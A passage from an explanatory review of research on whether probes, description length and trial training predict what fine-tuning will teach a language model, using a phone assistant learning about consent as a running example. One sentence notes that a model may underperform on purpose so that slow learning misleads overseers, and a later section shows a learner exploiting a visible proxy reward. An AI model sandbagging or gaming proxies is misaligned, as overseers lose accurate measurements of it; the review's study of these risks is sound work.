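The paper also considers why a handful of labels can sometimes change a model's behaviour completely. Donoway and colleagues say that a yes-or-no label can supply many bits by ruling out all but one of the model's candidate rules, but only a very surprising label supplies that much. Suppose 1,024 rules are equally likely and only one predicts "consent" for a certain thread. The label "consent" would then supply 10 bits, but its probability would be only 1 in 1,024. On average, a yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit about which rule is right. A model that learns from a handful of labels therefore probably had only a few plausible rules to choose from, which is a good reason to read quick learning as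 a sign that the distinction was already there.

Donoway and colleagues report these patterns in language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. In the most convincing test, they first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with the usual symbols, and then trained it on a task that needed the skill. Training on the second task now looked like elicitation and took roughly 10 to 100 times less information. Because the researchers had taught the skill themselves, this result is better evidence than a comparison between models that differ in many ways.

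EDL depends on the training method, so overseers can compare two results only if the learning rate and other settings are the same. The theory covers training on labelled examples and does not yet extend to reinforcement learning. Like the description length of a probe, EDL also can't distinguish consent from an easy cue such as the word "sorry". Overseers should therefore test the trained copy on counterfactual pairs before concluding that the model represented consent before training. A model may also underperform on purpose, so bad answers or slow learning would not show that it lacks a distinction.

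#### Rewards assigned at random

Trial training has the same weakness as a probe, because the model may learn the distinction from the labelled answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that never reveals which answers are correct. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. In this test, a coin toss decides the reward for each answer.

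If R is the reward, C is whether the answer was correct, X is the question and H is the history of training so far, then

I(R; C | H, X) = 0,

which means that the reward carries no information about correctness. The proof imagines two answer keys that disagree. Given the same coin tosses and other random draws, the model would receive the same questions, write the same answers and get the same rewards under either key. Training would therefore go the same way at every step, so the model can't have learned from it which key is right.

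Some language models still improve when the rewards are random. Mao and colleagues suggest that the prompt brings out useful behaviour and that random rewards sometimes strengthen it. To test the prompt's role, they replaced the questions in the training prompts with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, one model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, its accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every run.

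The researchers use the test to estimate reachability, their term for the best average performance that a permitted kind of training can achieve from a given starting point within a fixed budget. They compared checkpoints (saved versions) of the seven-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 on arithmetic word problems. An early checkpoint gained less than one percentage point on average, whether the rewards were correct or random. One from the end of the main pretraining stage started at 2.5% accuracy and gained 79.5 points with correct rewards, but only 4.3 with random ones. A slightly later checkpoint, saved after training had moved on to more carefully selected data, started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points with random rewards.

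The later of those last two checkpoints also gained more when both trained on the same recorded answers with the same coin tosses. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The difference must therefore come from the models and not from which answers happened to earn a reward.

The test is too unstable to rely on yet. Across twelve checkpoints from the later stage of training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8 points, which came from four of eight runs. Some of the paper's results are for the best run, but the average is a fairer measure because picking the best run requires the correct answers, which the test is supposed to keep out.

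A failed test also provides little information. The checkpoint that gained only 4.3 points from random rewards learned the task very well once the rewards were correct. A success is more informative, but Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have learned to produce its answers more reliably.

The experiments covered arithmetic, programming and questions about invented facts. Whether Maria has consented is a yes-or-no question, so random rewards might just push the assistant towards always giving the same answer. Overseers who want to try the method on values should first check that it works on a yes-or-no distinction they already know the model represents.

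## Do these measurements predict what fine-tuning will do?

The phone assistant's overseers plan to train it, so measuring its representations helps them only if a distinction that looks easy to read before training is also easy to teach. Liang and colleagues' work on technical drawings was encouraging, since a little fine-tuning brought the models' answers roughly up to the level of the probes. One case can't establish a rule, so other researchers have compared measurements with training results across many distinctions or many models.

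### When an easier cue fits the same lessons

Suppose that in the overseers' training threads, everyone who refuses writes "sorry" and nobody who agrees does. The assistant could get every example right either by tracking consent or by checking for an apology. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) studied which rule a model learns in such cases. They call the property that determines the right answer the target feature, which here is consent. A spurious feature, here the absence of an apology, usually accompanies the target in training but doesn't determine the answer.

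They expected the outcome to depend on two quantities. One is how hard the two features are to extract from the model, measured by description length:

relative extractability = description length of the spurious feature / description length of the target.

If the labels for apologies take 60 bits and the labels for consent take 300, the ratio is 0.2, so consent is much harder to extract than apologies. The other quantity is the share of training examples that have the spurious feature (an apology) without the target (consent). Only these examples penalise a model for relying on the apology.

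The first experiments used a small network trained from scratch on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always whether the sequence contained the number 2. When the target was whether it contained the number 1, the two features were about equally easy to extract, and the network stopped making mistakes on misleading sequences once these made up 0.1% of the training data. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, that feature was much harder to extract than the spurious one (a ratio of 0.001), and the network kept relying on the number 2 even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

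Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They built 20 datasets, each with a different pair of features. In one, the target was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the sentence started with a word such as "often". For each dataset they found the smallest share of misleading examples at which the model became nearly perfect at the task.

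The harder the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the more misleading examples the models needed to learn it. The Spearman correlation between the target's relative extractability and the share of misleading examples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, models tended to learn it even if no training example separated the two.

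When the researchers tested each target feature on its own, BERT and T5 could learn it with over 99% accuracy. So a model that relied on the spurious feature could have learned the target feature, but the spurious feature was easier and already explained nearly all of its training data.

Lovering and colleagues calculated description length by training the whole model to detect each feature. Their measure is therefore closer to trial training than to probing frozen activations, so these correlations don't directly support using such probes. They also note that they haven't shown that extractability causes a model to rely on a feature. Testing that would require making a feature easier to extract and then checking whether the model relies on it more.

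#### The same pattern with rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with reinforcement learning. They gave GPT-2 the beginnings of film reviews and rewarded it for continuing in a positive tone if the target feature was present and in a negative tone if not. In one task, each prompt started with a rating out of ten. The target feature was a rating above six, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating.

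Again, harder targets needed more misleading examples before the model handled such prompts well. A task about the words "film" and "movie" needed 1%, the rating task needed 5%, and a task that involved counting spaces needed 50%.

In the last of these tasks, the extra examples also lowered the model's reward on prompts that contained the target. The drop was sharp when half the training prompts were misleading and only a quarter still contained the target. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. If the phone assistant's overseers add many refusals without apologies, they should also add clear cases of consent, or the assistant may learn to refuse everyone.

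Prompts with the target feature but not the spurious one never appeared in training, and results on them were mixed. Cruz and colleagues also left out runs in which the model did badly on prompts with neither feature. They think this matches normal practice, but it means the correlation describes only training that basically worked.

### Facts that a model can build on

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) is a much larger study that used frozen activations and newer models. It tested eleven language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on 70 relations, such as the one between a place and its continent.

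They replaced the answers to each relation with random labels, usually animals. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned the model on some of the places, so that it learned, for example, that the emblem of Paris in a certain novel is a crab. They never mentioned continents or explained the rule. Then they asked about places left out of the fine-tuning. A model that answers "crab" for Munich must have used something it already represented about Munich, because nothing in its training linked Munich to crabs.

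Before fine-tuning, the researchers trained a linear probe to read the original answer, such as the continent, from the model's activations at the place name, and tested it on places it had not seen. Within each model, probe accuracy (minus a baseline close to chance) correlated with accuracy after fine-tuning at 0.87 to 0.92 across the 70 relations. A straight-line prediction from probe accuracy therefore accounts for about 76% to 85% of the variation in accuracy after fine-tuning.

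Some relations might be easier in every respect, so the researchers controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, the number of possible answers, the number of training subjects, and how often the subjects occur in a large collection of web text. With all four controls, the correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82. In the smallest model, changing the random labels or replacing animals with words from 13 other categories made almost no difference.

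Asking the model was a weaker test. The model's accuracy on the original facts correlated with the result of fine-tuning at 0.63 to 0.74, but this fell to 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for the probe's accuracy. Mehri and Schütze call a fact inert if a model can state it but can't build on it in a given task. For example, the phone assistant might correctly answer "Has Maria agreed?" and still be slow to learn a rule based on her agreement.

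The fine-tuned models' mistakes also matched the probe's more often than chance. If a fine-tuned model answers "zebra" for Munich, it has in effect put Munich in Asia. In 21.5% of errors, the wrong answer recovered this way was among the probe's top three answers, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. The pretrained model's top three included the wrong answer in 11.5% of errors, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

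The high correlation is less surprising given how similar the two tasks are. The probe is given the continents of some places and has to work out the rest. The fine-tuned model does the same with animals, which are new names for the continents. Still, many overseers face a similar task. Training the phone assistant means attaching "disclose" and "refuse" to the two sides of a distinction, and the probe uses the same two sides as its labels. The study is good evidence for that use of probes, but it didn't include an easier cue competing with the real one, and its test cases were of the same kind as its training cases.

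### Similar models, different results

Developers may also want to know which of several models will learn a distinction best. Yang and Park (2026) tested this in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* with 278 small transformers. All had six layers and the same training data, and they differed only in the random seed, which set their initial parameters and the order of the data.

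The models learned about 5,175 cities from statements such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, so a model had to infer the map from these statements. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines, each connecting two cities. During fine-tuning, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test mixed cities from both groups and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10 degrees.

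The models' final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. The researchers counted a model as good if it scored at least 0.30, and only 15 did. Testing only the familiar kind of question would have missed the failures, because the median model scored 0.89 there and many high-scoring models failed the mixed test.

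#### What the measurements could find

The researchers then checked whether measurements of the pretrained models could have identified the good ones. Summaries of the representation's shape predicted the mixed-test score very poorly, with no correlation stronger than 0.16 in either direction. These summaries included how many dimensions the activations used, how far apart the two groups of cities were, and how well a linear map could recover the cities' coordinates. Pretraining loss did better, with a correlation of −0.41, but only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest loss were good.

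A linear probe for the answer did best at picking out good models. Before any fine-tuning, it read the correct angle from the frozen model's activations at the point where the answer was due. Of the 27 models with the highest probe scores, 7 were good.

| | Good | Not good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth by probe score | 7 | 20 | 27 |
| All others | 8 | 243 | 251 |
| Total | 15 | 263 | 278 |

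The probe's hit rate was therefore 7 out of 15, or 47%, so a developer who kept only the top tenth would have discarded more than half of the good models. The false alarm rate was only 20 out of 263, or about 8%, but good models were so rare that 20 of the 27 selected models, or 74%, were false alarms. The probe's advantage over pretraining loss is also uncertain, because the confidence interval for the difference between the two selections includes zero.

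The probe could still save work as a first filter. A model picked at random from the full set would have a 5% chance of being good, compared with 26% for one from the top tenth. Fine-tuning five random models from the top tenth would turn up at least one good model about 81% of the time, compared with 24% for five from the full set.

Luck during fine-tuning doesn't explain why the measurements did so poorly. Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 of the models, chosen at random, ten times each with different seeds. About 74% of the variation in scores came from differences between the pretrained models, so a perfect measurement of those models could have a correlation of up to about 0.86 (√0.74) with scores from single runs. The models contained much more information about their future performance than the measurements captured.

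### Changing the representation

Yang and Park also changed the representations directly, which can show causation where correlations can't. In one experiment, they fed the cities' true coordinates into the models' layers as an extra input during both pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed test rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that each city had a consistent but wrong location, accuracy stayed at 0.17. The shuffled input identified each city just as clearly, so the correct geometry must have made the difference. But the models still needed the coordinates at test time, so the experiment resembles adding a new sensor more than improving a learned representation.

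Another experiment copied a representation from one model to another. In representation distillation, training pulls a model's activations towards those of a teacher, here another model, by adding a penalty

‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²,

where h₅ stands for the activations after the fifth layer on text x. Yang and Park first applied this penalty while a poor model read ordinary pretraining text, then kept it on during fine-tuning. The accuracy of two poor models rose from 0.10 and 0.08 to 0.28 and 0.27. Penalising a model for moving away from its own earlier activations gave no such improvement, so the gain depended on having a good teacher.

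Training the same poor models to match the good model's next-token probabilities didn't help. They agreed with it more often afterwards, but their accuracy on the mixed test was only 0.07. Two models can therefore behave almost identically before fine-tuning and respond to it very differently, which is a good reason to look at activations when they are available.

#### Maps that stayed separate

Some distinctions depend on relating two areas that a model has learned about separately. To study this, Yang and Park pretrained models on statements that never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. These models formed two maps with no reliable connection between them. None of 30 fine-tuning runs scored above 0.205, the researchers' threshold for real generalization, on the test that mixed the two groups of cities.

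The researchers also tested whether supplying the missing statements later would fix the problem. They trained such models on all seven of the original tasks with cities from both groups, then fine-tuned them on angles. None of the 25 runs passed the threshold. The two maps became less sharply separated but did not merge. Distilling the representation of a model that had learned a single map raised accuracy to 0.32, even though the fine-tuning examples still never mixed the two groups.

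Later training failed to join the maps in all 25 runs. More of it might work, but the result is a reason not to assume that fine-tuning can fill any gap. If the phone assistant represented consent to share a number and consent to share a medical record in unrelated ways, training it on one might do little to improve how it handles the other.

#### A test in language models

Yang and Park repeated the distillation experiment in Pythia, a family of language models that its developers trained several times with different seeds. The new task was to combine two facts about invented people, such as the city where someone lives and the country that city is in. In a weak model with 160 million parameters, accuracy on new combinations was 0.22 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.40 after distillation from a strong model. Pulling the model towards its own original activations at the same layer gave 0.26.

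Distillation also worked in models with 410 million parameters, but only in deep layers and with a light penalty. At those layers, it beat the control that used the model's own activations in 22 of 24 comparisons. These models are tiny by 2026 standards, so it is unclear whether differences between seeds matter as much in the largest systems.

### Why one study found so much more than the other

Mehri and Schütze found that a simple probe predicted most of the variation, while Yang and Park found measurements that predicted little. One likely reason is that Mehri and Schütze compared relations within one model, where some distinctions are easy to read and others barely readable, whereas Yang and Park compared models on one task. Those models had identical kinds of pretraining, so the differences between them may have been much subtler. A probe could show that a model represents continents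 better than elevations without being able to show which of two similar models represents continents better.

The tests also required different kinds of generalization. Munich is a new case of the same kind as Paris, but a question that mixes American and European cities requires the model to combine the two groups in a way it never practised during fine-tuning. We can't expect a probe trained on familiar cases to reliably predict whether the model will succeed at this, because a representation may support answers within each group without relating the groups correctly.

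Model size and training data could matter too. The models in the first study had at least two billion parameters and learned from varied text, while the 278 small models learned only geometry. Larger models might form representations that vary less with the random seed. Comparing large models that differ only in their seeds would test this but would be expensive.

The measurements also differed. Mehri and Schütze's probe tested for the exact distinction on which they based the new task. The summaries that failed in Yang and Park's study described the representation as a whole, and the probe for the angle did better than any of them. This suggests that overseers should measure the distinction they plan to teach and put little trust in general scores of representation quality.

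*A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) shows how a general score can go wrong. Li trained each of several small transformers on one of two artificial datasets. Dataset A had a rich, repetitive background pattern, but only 10% of its sequences contained the clue that mattered for a later task. Dataset B had a simpler background, and 95% of its sequences contained the clue. A score for the total structure a model had learned, based almost entirely on its prediction loss, always ranked the models trained on A higher.

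Li then changed the background and tested how well a probe on the frozen activations could do the task. Models trained on B did better in two of three runs, by 25 and 47 percentage points, and the third was almost a tie. When Li made the clue equally common in both datasets, the average difference in accuracy fell to less than one point. The score still strongly favoured A because it mostly measured the background.

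Three runs with small models can't show how often this happens, and Li tested probes rather than fine-tuned models. But one counterexample is enough to show that a higher score doesn't guarantee a better result.

### How much anyone could forecast

Even a perfect measurement before training would leave some uncertainty, because fine-tuning involves chance. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, ask how much of it a short trial run can remove. (They call such runs probing, but their method doesn't involve reading activations.) They consider the best possible forecast of a model's final score after an amount c of trial training, and split its expected squared error into two parts:

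L(c) = L_int + V_opt(c).

V_opt is the uncertainty that watching more of the training would remove, and L_int is the uncertainty that would remain after watching all of it. Under certain assumptions about how training converges, V_opt can't shrink faster than about K/c^α, where K and α depend on the task and the training method.

As an invented example, suppose L_int is 4, K is 100, and V_opt shrinks at exactly that rate. The table gives the forecast's typical error, the square root of L(c), in points of accuracy.

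| Amount of trial training | Typical error if α = 1 | Typical error if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| 25 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 3.7 |

No amount of trial training reduces the typical error below 2 points. The best time to stop is when a little more training would not improve the forecast enough to justify it. If each extra unit of training must reduce squared error by at least 0.1 to be justified, the best trial lasts about 32 units when α is 1 and 63 when α is 0.5.

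Luo and colleagues sort tasks into three groups. For some tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the result is predictable almost from the start. For others, such as school mathematics problems, forecasts based on early training are poor and improve slowly. For a third group, which includes tasks with unreliable labels, forecasts stay poor however long the trial lasts. To measure how fast uncertainty fell, the researchers ran 1,500 training runs for each task and trial length. That is far too many for a developer to repeat before every project, and they intend the method as a way to learn about types of task in advance.

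They attribute L_int partly to a mismatch between the model and the data, which is questionable. Someone who has watched the entire training run knows the finished model, so the only remaining uncertainty should come from the evaluation itself. A model badly suited to its data may have a low score that is very easy to predict. For the phone assistant's overseers, inconsistent consent labels in the test set would limit any forecast, including one based on a perfect probe.

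#### A trial that limits change

Yang and Park's results suggest that a trial run of fine-tuning is more informative if it limits how quickly the model can change its representations. During ordinary fine-tuning, nearly all their models learned to answer the familiar questions, and models with poor representations did so by changing those representations. Yang and Park therefore repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on rapid changes to the fifth layer's activations. Models with good representations could still learn the task, but many of the others could no longer fit even the training questions.

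Accuracy on familiar questions now ranged from 0.10 to 0.86. This accuracy separated the models that generalized from the rest with an AUROC of 0.95, without using any mixed questions. It was a much better check than any measurement of the untrained representation. But the check requires a training run for each model, and the penalty needs tuning because too strong a penalty also stopped good models from learning. The check hasn't been shown to work for yes-or-no distinctions such as consent.

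### What value training inherits

The experiments so far mostly concern facts, grammar and geometry, but there is also evidence that training on human preferences builds on what a model already represents. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on two families of language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

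Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier study had compared two reward models from the same developer, trained with the same preference data. The one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "Love", and the one based on Llama to "Freedom". The new study used 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists had classified. Reward models based on Llama ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", relatively high. Those based on Gemma gave higher ranks to words about communion, meaning relationships with others, such as "friends" and "love".

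The difference was already present before the reward training. Llama and Gemma gave different probabilities to the same words, both as pretrained models and after their developers had trained them to follow instructions. To find the words that differed most, Christian and colleagues used the score

½(p + q)(log q − log p),

where p is the probability that Gemma gives a word and q is the probability that Llama gives it. If Gemma gives a word 10% and Llama gives it 40%, the score is 0.25 × 1.39, or about 0.35. The first factor keeps very rare words from dominating, since a word with a probability of one in a million under Llama and one in a billion under Gemma would score almost zero. With two small models, "Freedom" had the highest score of all tokens and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairs of instruction-trained models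 they compared, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters.

#### How long the difference lasts

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma models with two to three billion parameters, using identical data and settings. The gap between the two families was widest at the start and narrowed early, but in a run on about 77,000 preference pairs it stopped closing about a third of the way through. Across runs of different sizes, training on roughly 100,000 pairs largely removed the gap. Reward models based on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both with that much data. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 preferences also kept a large gap, though the training method deliberately preserved more of the original model.

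Both families can obviously tell love from freedom, so they aren't missing a distinction. They inherited a tendency to prefer one over the other. One plausible reason it lasted is that few preference pairs require choosing between the two, so little in the training data corrects it. Overseers can look for such tendencies before training by comparing the probabilities a model gives to different answers. However, the study looked mainly at one-word answers, and a tendency there may not carry over to advice on a difficult personal problem.

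The Kempner Institute's *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* supports the same conclusion with a different method. It describes how models balance goals such as being informative and being polite. The models' values shifted most early in training, and the choice of base model and pretraining data had more persistent effects than the choice of feedback data or training method.

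#### A signal for going well or badly

Rewards may also act on a general representation of success that the model already has. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026) describes language models that learned to move through a maze with no emotional or moral content. The researchers extracted one direction in the activations for rewarded paths and another for punished ones, then tested both on unrelated tasks.

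The two directions were almost exact opposites. Adding the punished direction to a model's activations made it report negative states, refuse more, express uncertainty and backtrack excessively. The direction also resembled the model's representations of negative emotions. These effects appeared even in models that had not yet been trained in the maze, so the researchers conclude that reinforcement learning used an existing representation of how well things are going. They do not claim that the models experience anything.

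Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a related direction in Qwen3-8B for how likely the model's current strategy is to succeed. They showed that training on preferences can raise this internal estimate for a rewarded behaviour, even one as arbitrary as using a certain word. This suggests that training can attach an existing signal for success to new behaviour. Overseers can't learn from this which situations the model can distinguish, so the phone assistant could have a clear signal for success and training could still attach it to threads without apologies instead of threads with consent.

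### When to rely on a check before training

A check is most reliable for ranking distinctions within one model. If a probe detects consent easily but can barely separate work numbers from home numbers, the phone assistant's overseers should expect to need more effort to teach the model the second distinction. Mehri and Schütze's results support this for factual relations in models of up to 27 billion parameters. The evidence for values is weaker. In Liu, Bhatia and colleagues' study of single-value training, similarity between representations explained less than half of the variation in the results.

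The ranking should include rival cues as well as the intended distinction. The overseers could compare the description length for consent with those for apologies, message length and the name of the person asking. If apologies are much easier to extract, a high probe score for consent gives little assurance that the fine-tuned model will rely on consent, so before training the overseers should add threads in which only one of the two appears. They can't calculate exactly how many they need, because the shares of such examples that worked for grammar in BERT or sentiment in GPT-2 may not apply to a larger model with many competing cues.

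A probe is only good enough to narrow similar models to a shortlist, and the final choice should be based on trial training. A good probe score or high accuracy on familiar threads doesn't reliably show that a lesson will carry over to a new area. The overseers have to test that directly, for example by training a copy of the model on phone numbers and testing it on medical records.

A low score is a reason to expect difficulty, but training can still succeed. BERT and T5 learned even the least extractable grammatical targets when no easier cue was available. The phone assistant may also be able to learn consent from a weak starting point if its training examples offer no easier way to get the right answers.

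## What a learner picks up from lessons whose reasons it cannot see

If the overseers skip these checks and train the phone assistant with labels based on consent records that only they can open, the assistant will still change, and its score on the training threads may well improve. It might drift towards the teacher's average behaviour, or rely on something visible that tends to accompany the hidden reason. It might also learn to give confident answers that have no basis in the case at hand.

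### Averaging over what the learner cannot see

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, worked out what happens when a learner copies a better-informed teacher. Let s be the full situation, which the teacher sees, and o = f(s) the part that reaches the learner. The teacher's policy π_teach(s) gives each action a probability. The learner's policy π(o) can depend only on o. Training minimizes the average of −log of the probability that the learner gives to the teacher's action. The policy with the lowest loss is

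π_copy(o) = E[π_teach(S) | f(S) = o],

which is the teacher's average action over all situations that look like o to the learner, weighted by how often each occurs in training.

The proof groups together the situations that look alike to the learner. The learner must use the same action probabilities π throughout a group, so its loss there depends on the teacher only through the teacher's average probabilities π̄, and equals −Σ π̄(a) log π(a), summed over the actions a. By Gibbs' inequality, this loss is smallest when π equals π̄. The proof assumes that the learner can represent any policy based on o and that training finds the best one.

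Suppose a teacher who is always right discloses a number in 70% of the threads that look alike to the phone assistant. The assistant learns to disclose it with 70% probability in each one, so it is wrong in 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of cases. Always disclosing would be wrong in only 30%, so copying a perfect teacher can produce more errors than following a crude rule.

#### The lighthouse

Weihs and colleagues illustrate the formula with an agent in a corridor whose positions run from −N to N. The agent starts in the middle, and the goal is at one end, chosen at random. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The learner remembers its own moves but sees only i squares in each direction. Until the learner has seen an end, the teacher's action is "left" in half of the situations that look the same to the learner and "right" in the other half. The learner therefore moves at random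 until an end comes into view, then heads for the goal.

If N is 10 and i is 1, a random walk takes 9² = 81 steps on average to reach a square from which the learner can see an end. The goal is then 1 or 19 steps away, which averages 10, so the learner takes 91 steps on average, while the teacher needs 10. The learner could have averaged 19 by picking a direction and keeping to it until it saw an end.

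This result depends on the learner training on situations where the agent has wandered back and forth. If the learner saw only recordings of the teacher's walks, it would treat its own last step as a sign of the correct direction, because a teacher that has stepped right always steps right again. The learner would pick a direction at random and stick to it, which works better, but no recording would show it what to do at an empty end.

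In a two-dimensional version, learners did nearly as well as their limited view allowed when the teacher had the same view, and much worse when the teacher could see even slightly further. The largest differences in view did not always produce the worst results.

#### Actions the teacher never needs

A teacher that knows the answer never demonstrates how to find it. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes two doors, one hiding gold and the other a tiger. Opening the gold door earns 10 points, opening the tiger door loses 100, and listening first loses 1 but reveals where the tiger is. The teacher already knows this, so it always opens the right door without listening. A learner that copies it doesn't listen either, so it opens a door at random and averages −45. Ignoring discounting, a learner that listened first would score 9.

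Weihs and colleagues tested a similar case, in which an agent had to cross a grid with rivers of lava. When the lights were already on, an agent trained by imitation scored 0.88 out of 1. When the agent had to switch on the lights first, it scored 0, because the teacher could find its way in the dark and never touched the switch.

In another of their tests, one of three doors gave a reward of 2 and the other two gave −2. A fourth door gave 1 but needed a ten-digit code. The teacher always opened the best door, so the formula predicts that a learner who can't tell which door is best will choose among the first three at random and average −0.67. Imitation scored −0.59. A method that copies the teacher only where the learner can reproduce its actions, and learns from rewards elsewhere, found the code and scored 1.

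For the phone assistant, the missing action would be to ask Maria. If the overseers look up her consent in their own records and then demonstrate the right reply, none of their demonstrations will include asking her.

#### Language models with a better-informed teacher

In on-policy self-distillation, the same language model is both student and teacher. The student receives a maths problem and writes a solution. The teacher receives the problem and a reference solution, and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point in the student's solution. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

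*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves that the student again does best by matching the teacher's average. It also shows that the remaining loss equals the mutual information between the teacher's next token and the hidden solution, given what the student sees. The average is at least as uncertain as the teacher's predictions typically are. In the lighthouse example, the teacher's choice has an entropy of 0 bits and the learner's has 1 bit, and training cannot remove the remaining loss of 1 bit.

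To see where the hidden solution mattered, researchers cut off attempts by Qwen3-1.7B partway and let the model finish them with or without it. On attempts that had originally failed, the model reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. On attempts that had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. Only about 28% of the attempts used in training had reached a correct answer, so most training was on attempts where the teacher relied heavily on information the student lacked.

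The student's entropy rose to 0.70 during ordinary training, compared with 0.49 when the researchers trained mostly on successful attempts. This fits the theory, though the researchers' limit on individual terms of the loss could also have pushed the student away from the teacher. The ordinary method still raised the model's average score on competition problems by 3.05 points, so a better-informed teacher can help despite the averaging. A strong enough student could also work out the solution from the problem, so the information this student misses is present in its input but hard to extract.

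*PAST* (2026) gives an extreme example in which a student learns nothing from a teacher that is always correct. The task is to write a string of bits that are all the same, and the student starts by writing random bits. The teacher knows the last bit of the student's attempt in advance and recommends that bit at every position, so its own strings are always correct. The student cannot see the last bit, so the recommendations average out to a 50% chance of each value, which matches how it already writes. With ten bits, it still succeeds only 0.2% of the time after training.

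Teachers that know the answer also tend to express less doubt. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) links this to worse reasoning in some of the students they train. Asking the teacher to include its uncertainty lengthened its responses from 1,873 to 3,098 tokens but only partly restored the missing expressions of doubt. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, describes the final answer as the riskiest information to give the teacher, because the student can't reconstruct it and the teacher has nothing left to work out.

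#### Averaging over preferences

Training on comparisons produces a different kind of average. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses "hidden context" to mean information that affects people's judgements but does not reach the reward model. It proves that preference learning combines judgements across hidden contexts by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others.

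Suppose raters can see whether an employee has consented but the phone assistant's reward model can't. In this invented example, 60% of employees have consented, and each reply's number is how many of the other two replies it beats.

| Reply | With consent (60%) | Without consent (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the number | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Refuse politely | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Ignore the request | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

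If raters compare only giving the number with refusing, they choose giving 60% of the time, so the reward model scores it higher in every thread. If they also compare both replies with ignoring the request, refusing ranks highest, although nobody has changed their mind about giving or refusing. The comparisons also don't record how bad a mistake is, so they would be the same even if disclosing a number without consent did ten times as much harm as a needless refusal.

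### Crediting a visible stand-in

A learner may also find something visible that partly predicts the hidden reason. Suppose the true reward for an answer is

R = x₁ − 2x₂,

where x₁ is how detailed the answer is and x₂ is how much private information it gives away. The learner sees how detailed the answer is but can't tell which details are private. Both features have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because detailed answers usually give more away.

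If the learner predicts the reward as a multiple of x₁, the weight with the smallest squared error is

w = Cov(R, x₁) / Var(x₁) = 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 1 − 1.6 = −0.6.

Each extra unit of detail adds 1 in value but comes with an average of 0.8 units of private information, which subtract 1.6. The learner therefore learns to avoid detail, even though detail is good in itself. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

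A weight of −0.6 gives the best linear predictions from x₁ alone on data like the training data, and more data of the same kind will only confirm it. The weight becomes harmful when the learner uses it to choose its answers. If the assistant makes its answers one unit less detailed by dropping only harmless facts, its predicted reward rises by 0.6 while the true reward falls by 1.

The result depends on the correlation. At 0.5 the weight would be 0, and the learner would be indifferent to detail. At −0.8 it would be 2.6, and the learner would value detail far too highly. If the overseers chose training examples in which the two features were uncorrelated, the learner would find the correct weight of 1, though it would still ignore privacy. (The teaching risk is about 0.89 in all these cases, because it doesn't depend on correlations.)

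Training examples where an easier cue gives the wrong answer can push a model towards the right feature, but only if the model can represent that feature. Otherwise, the examples can only make the model rely less on the cue.

#### The robot that spilled the food

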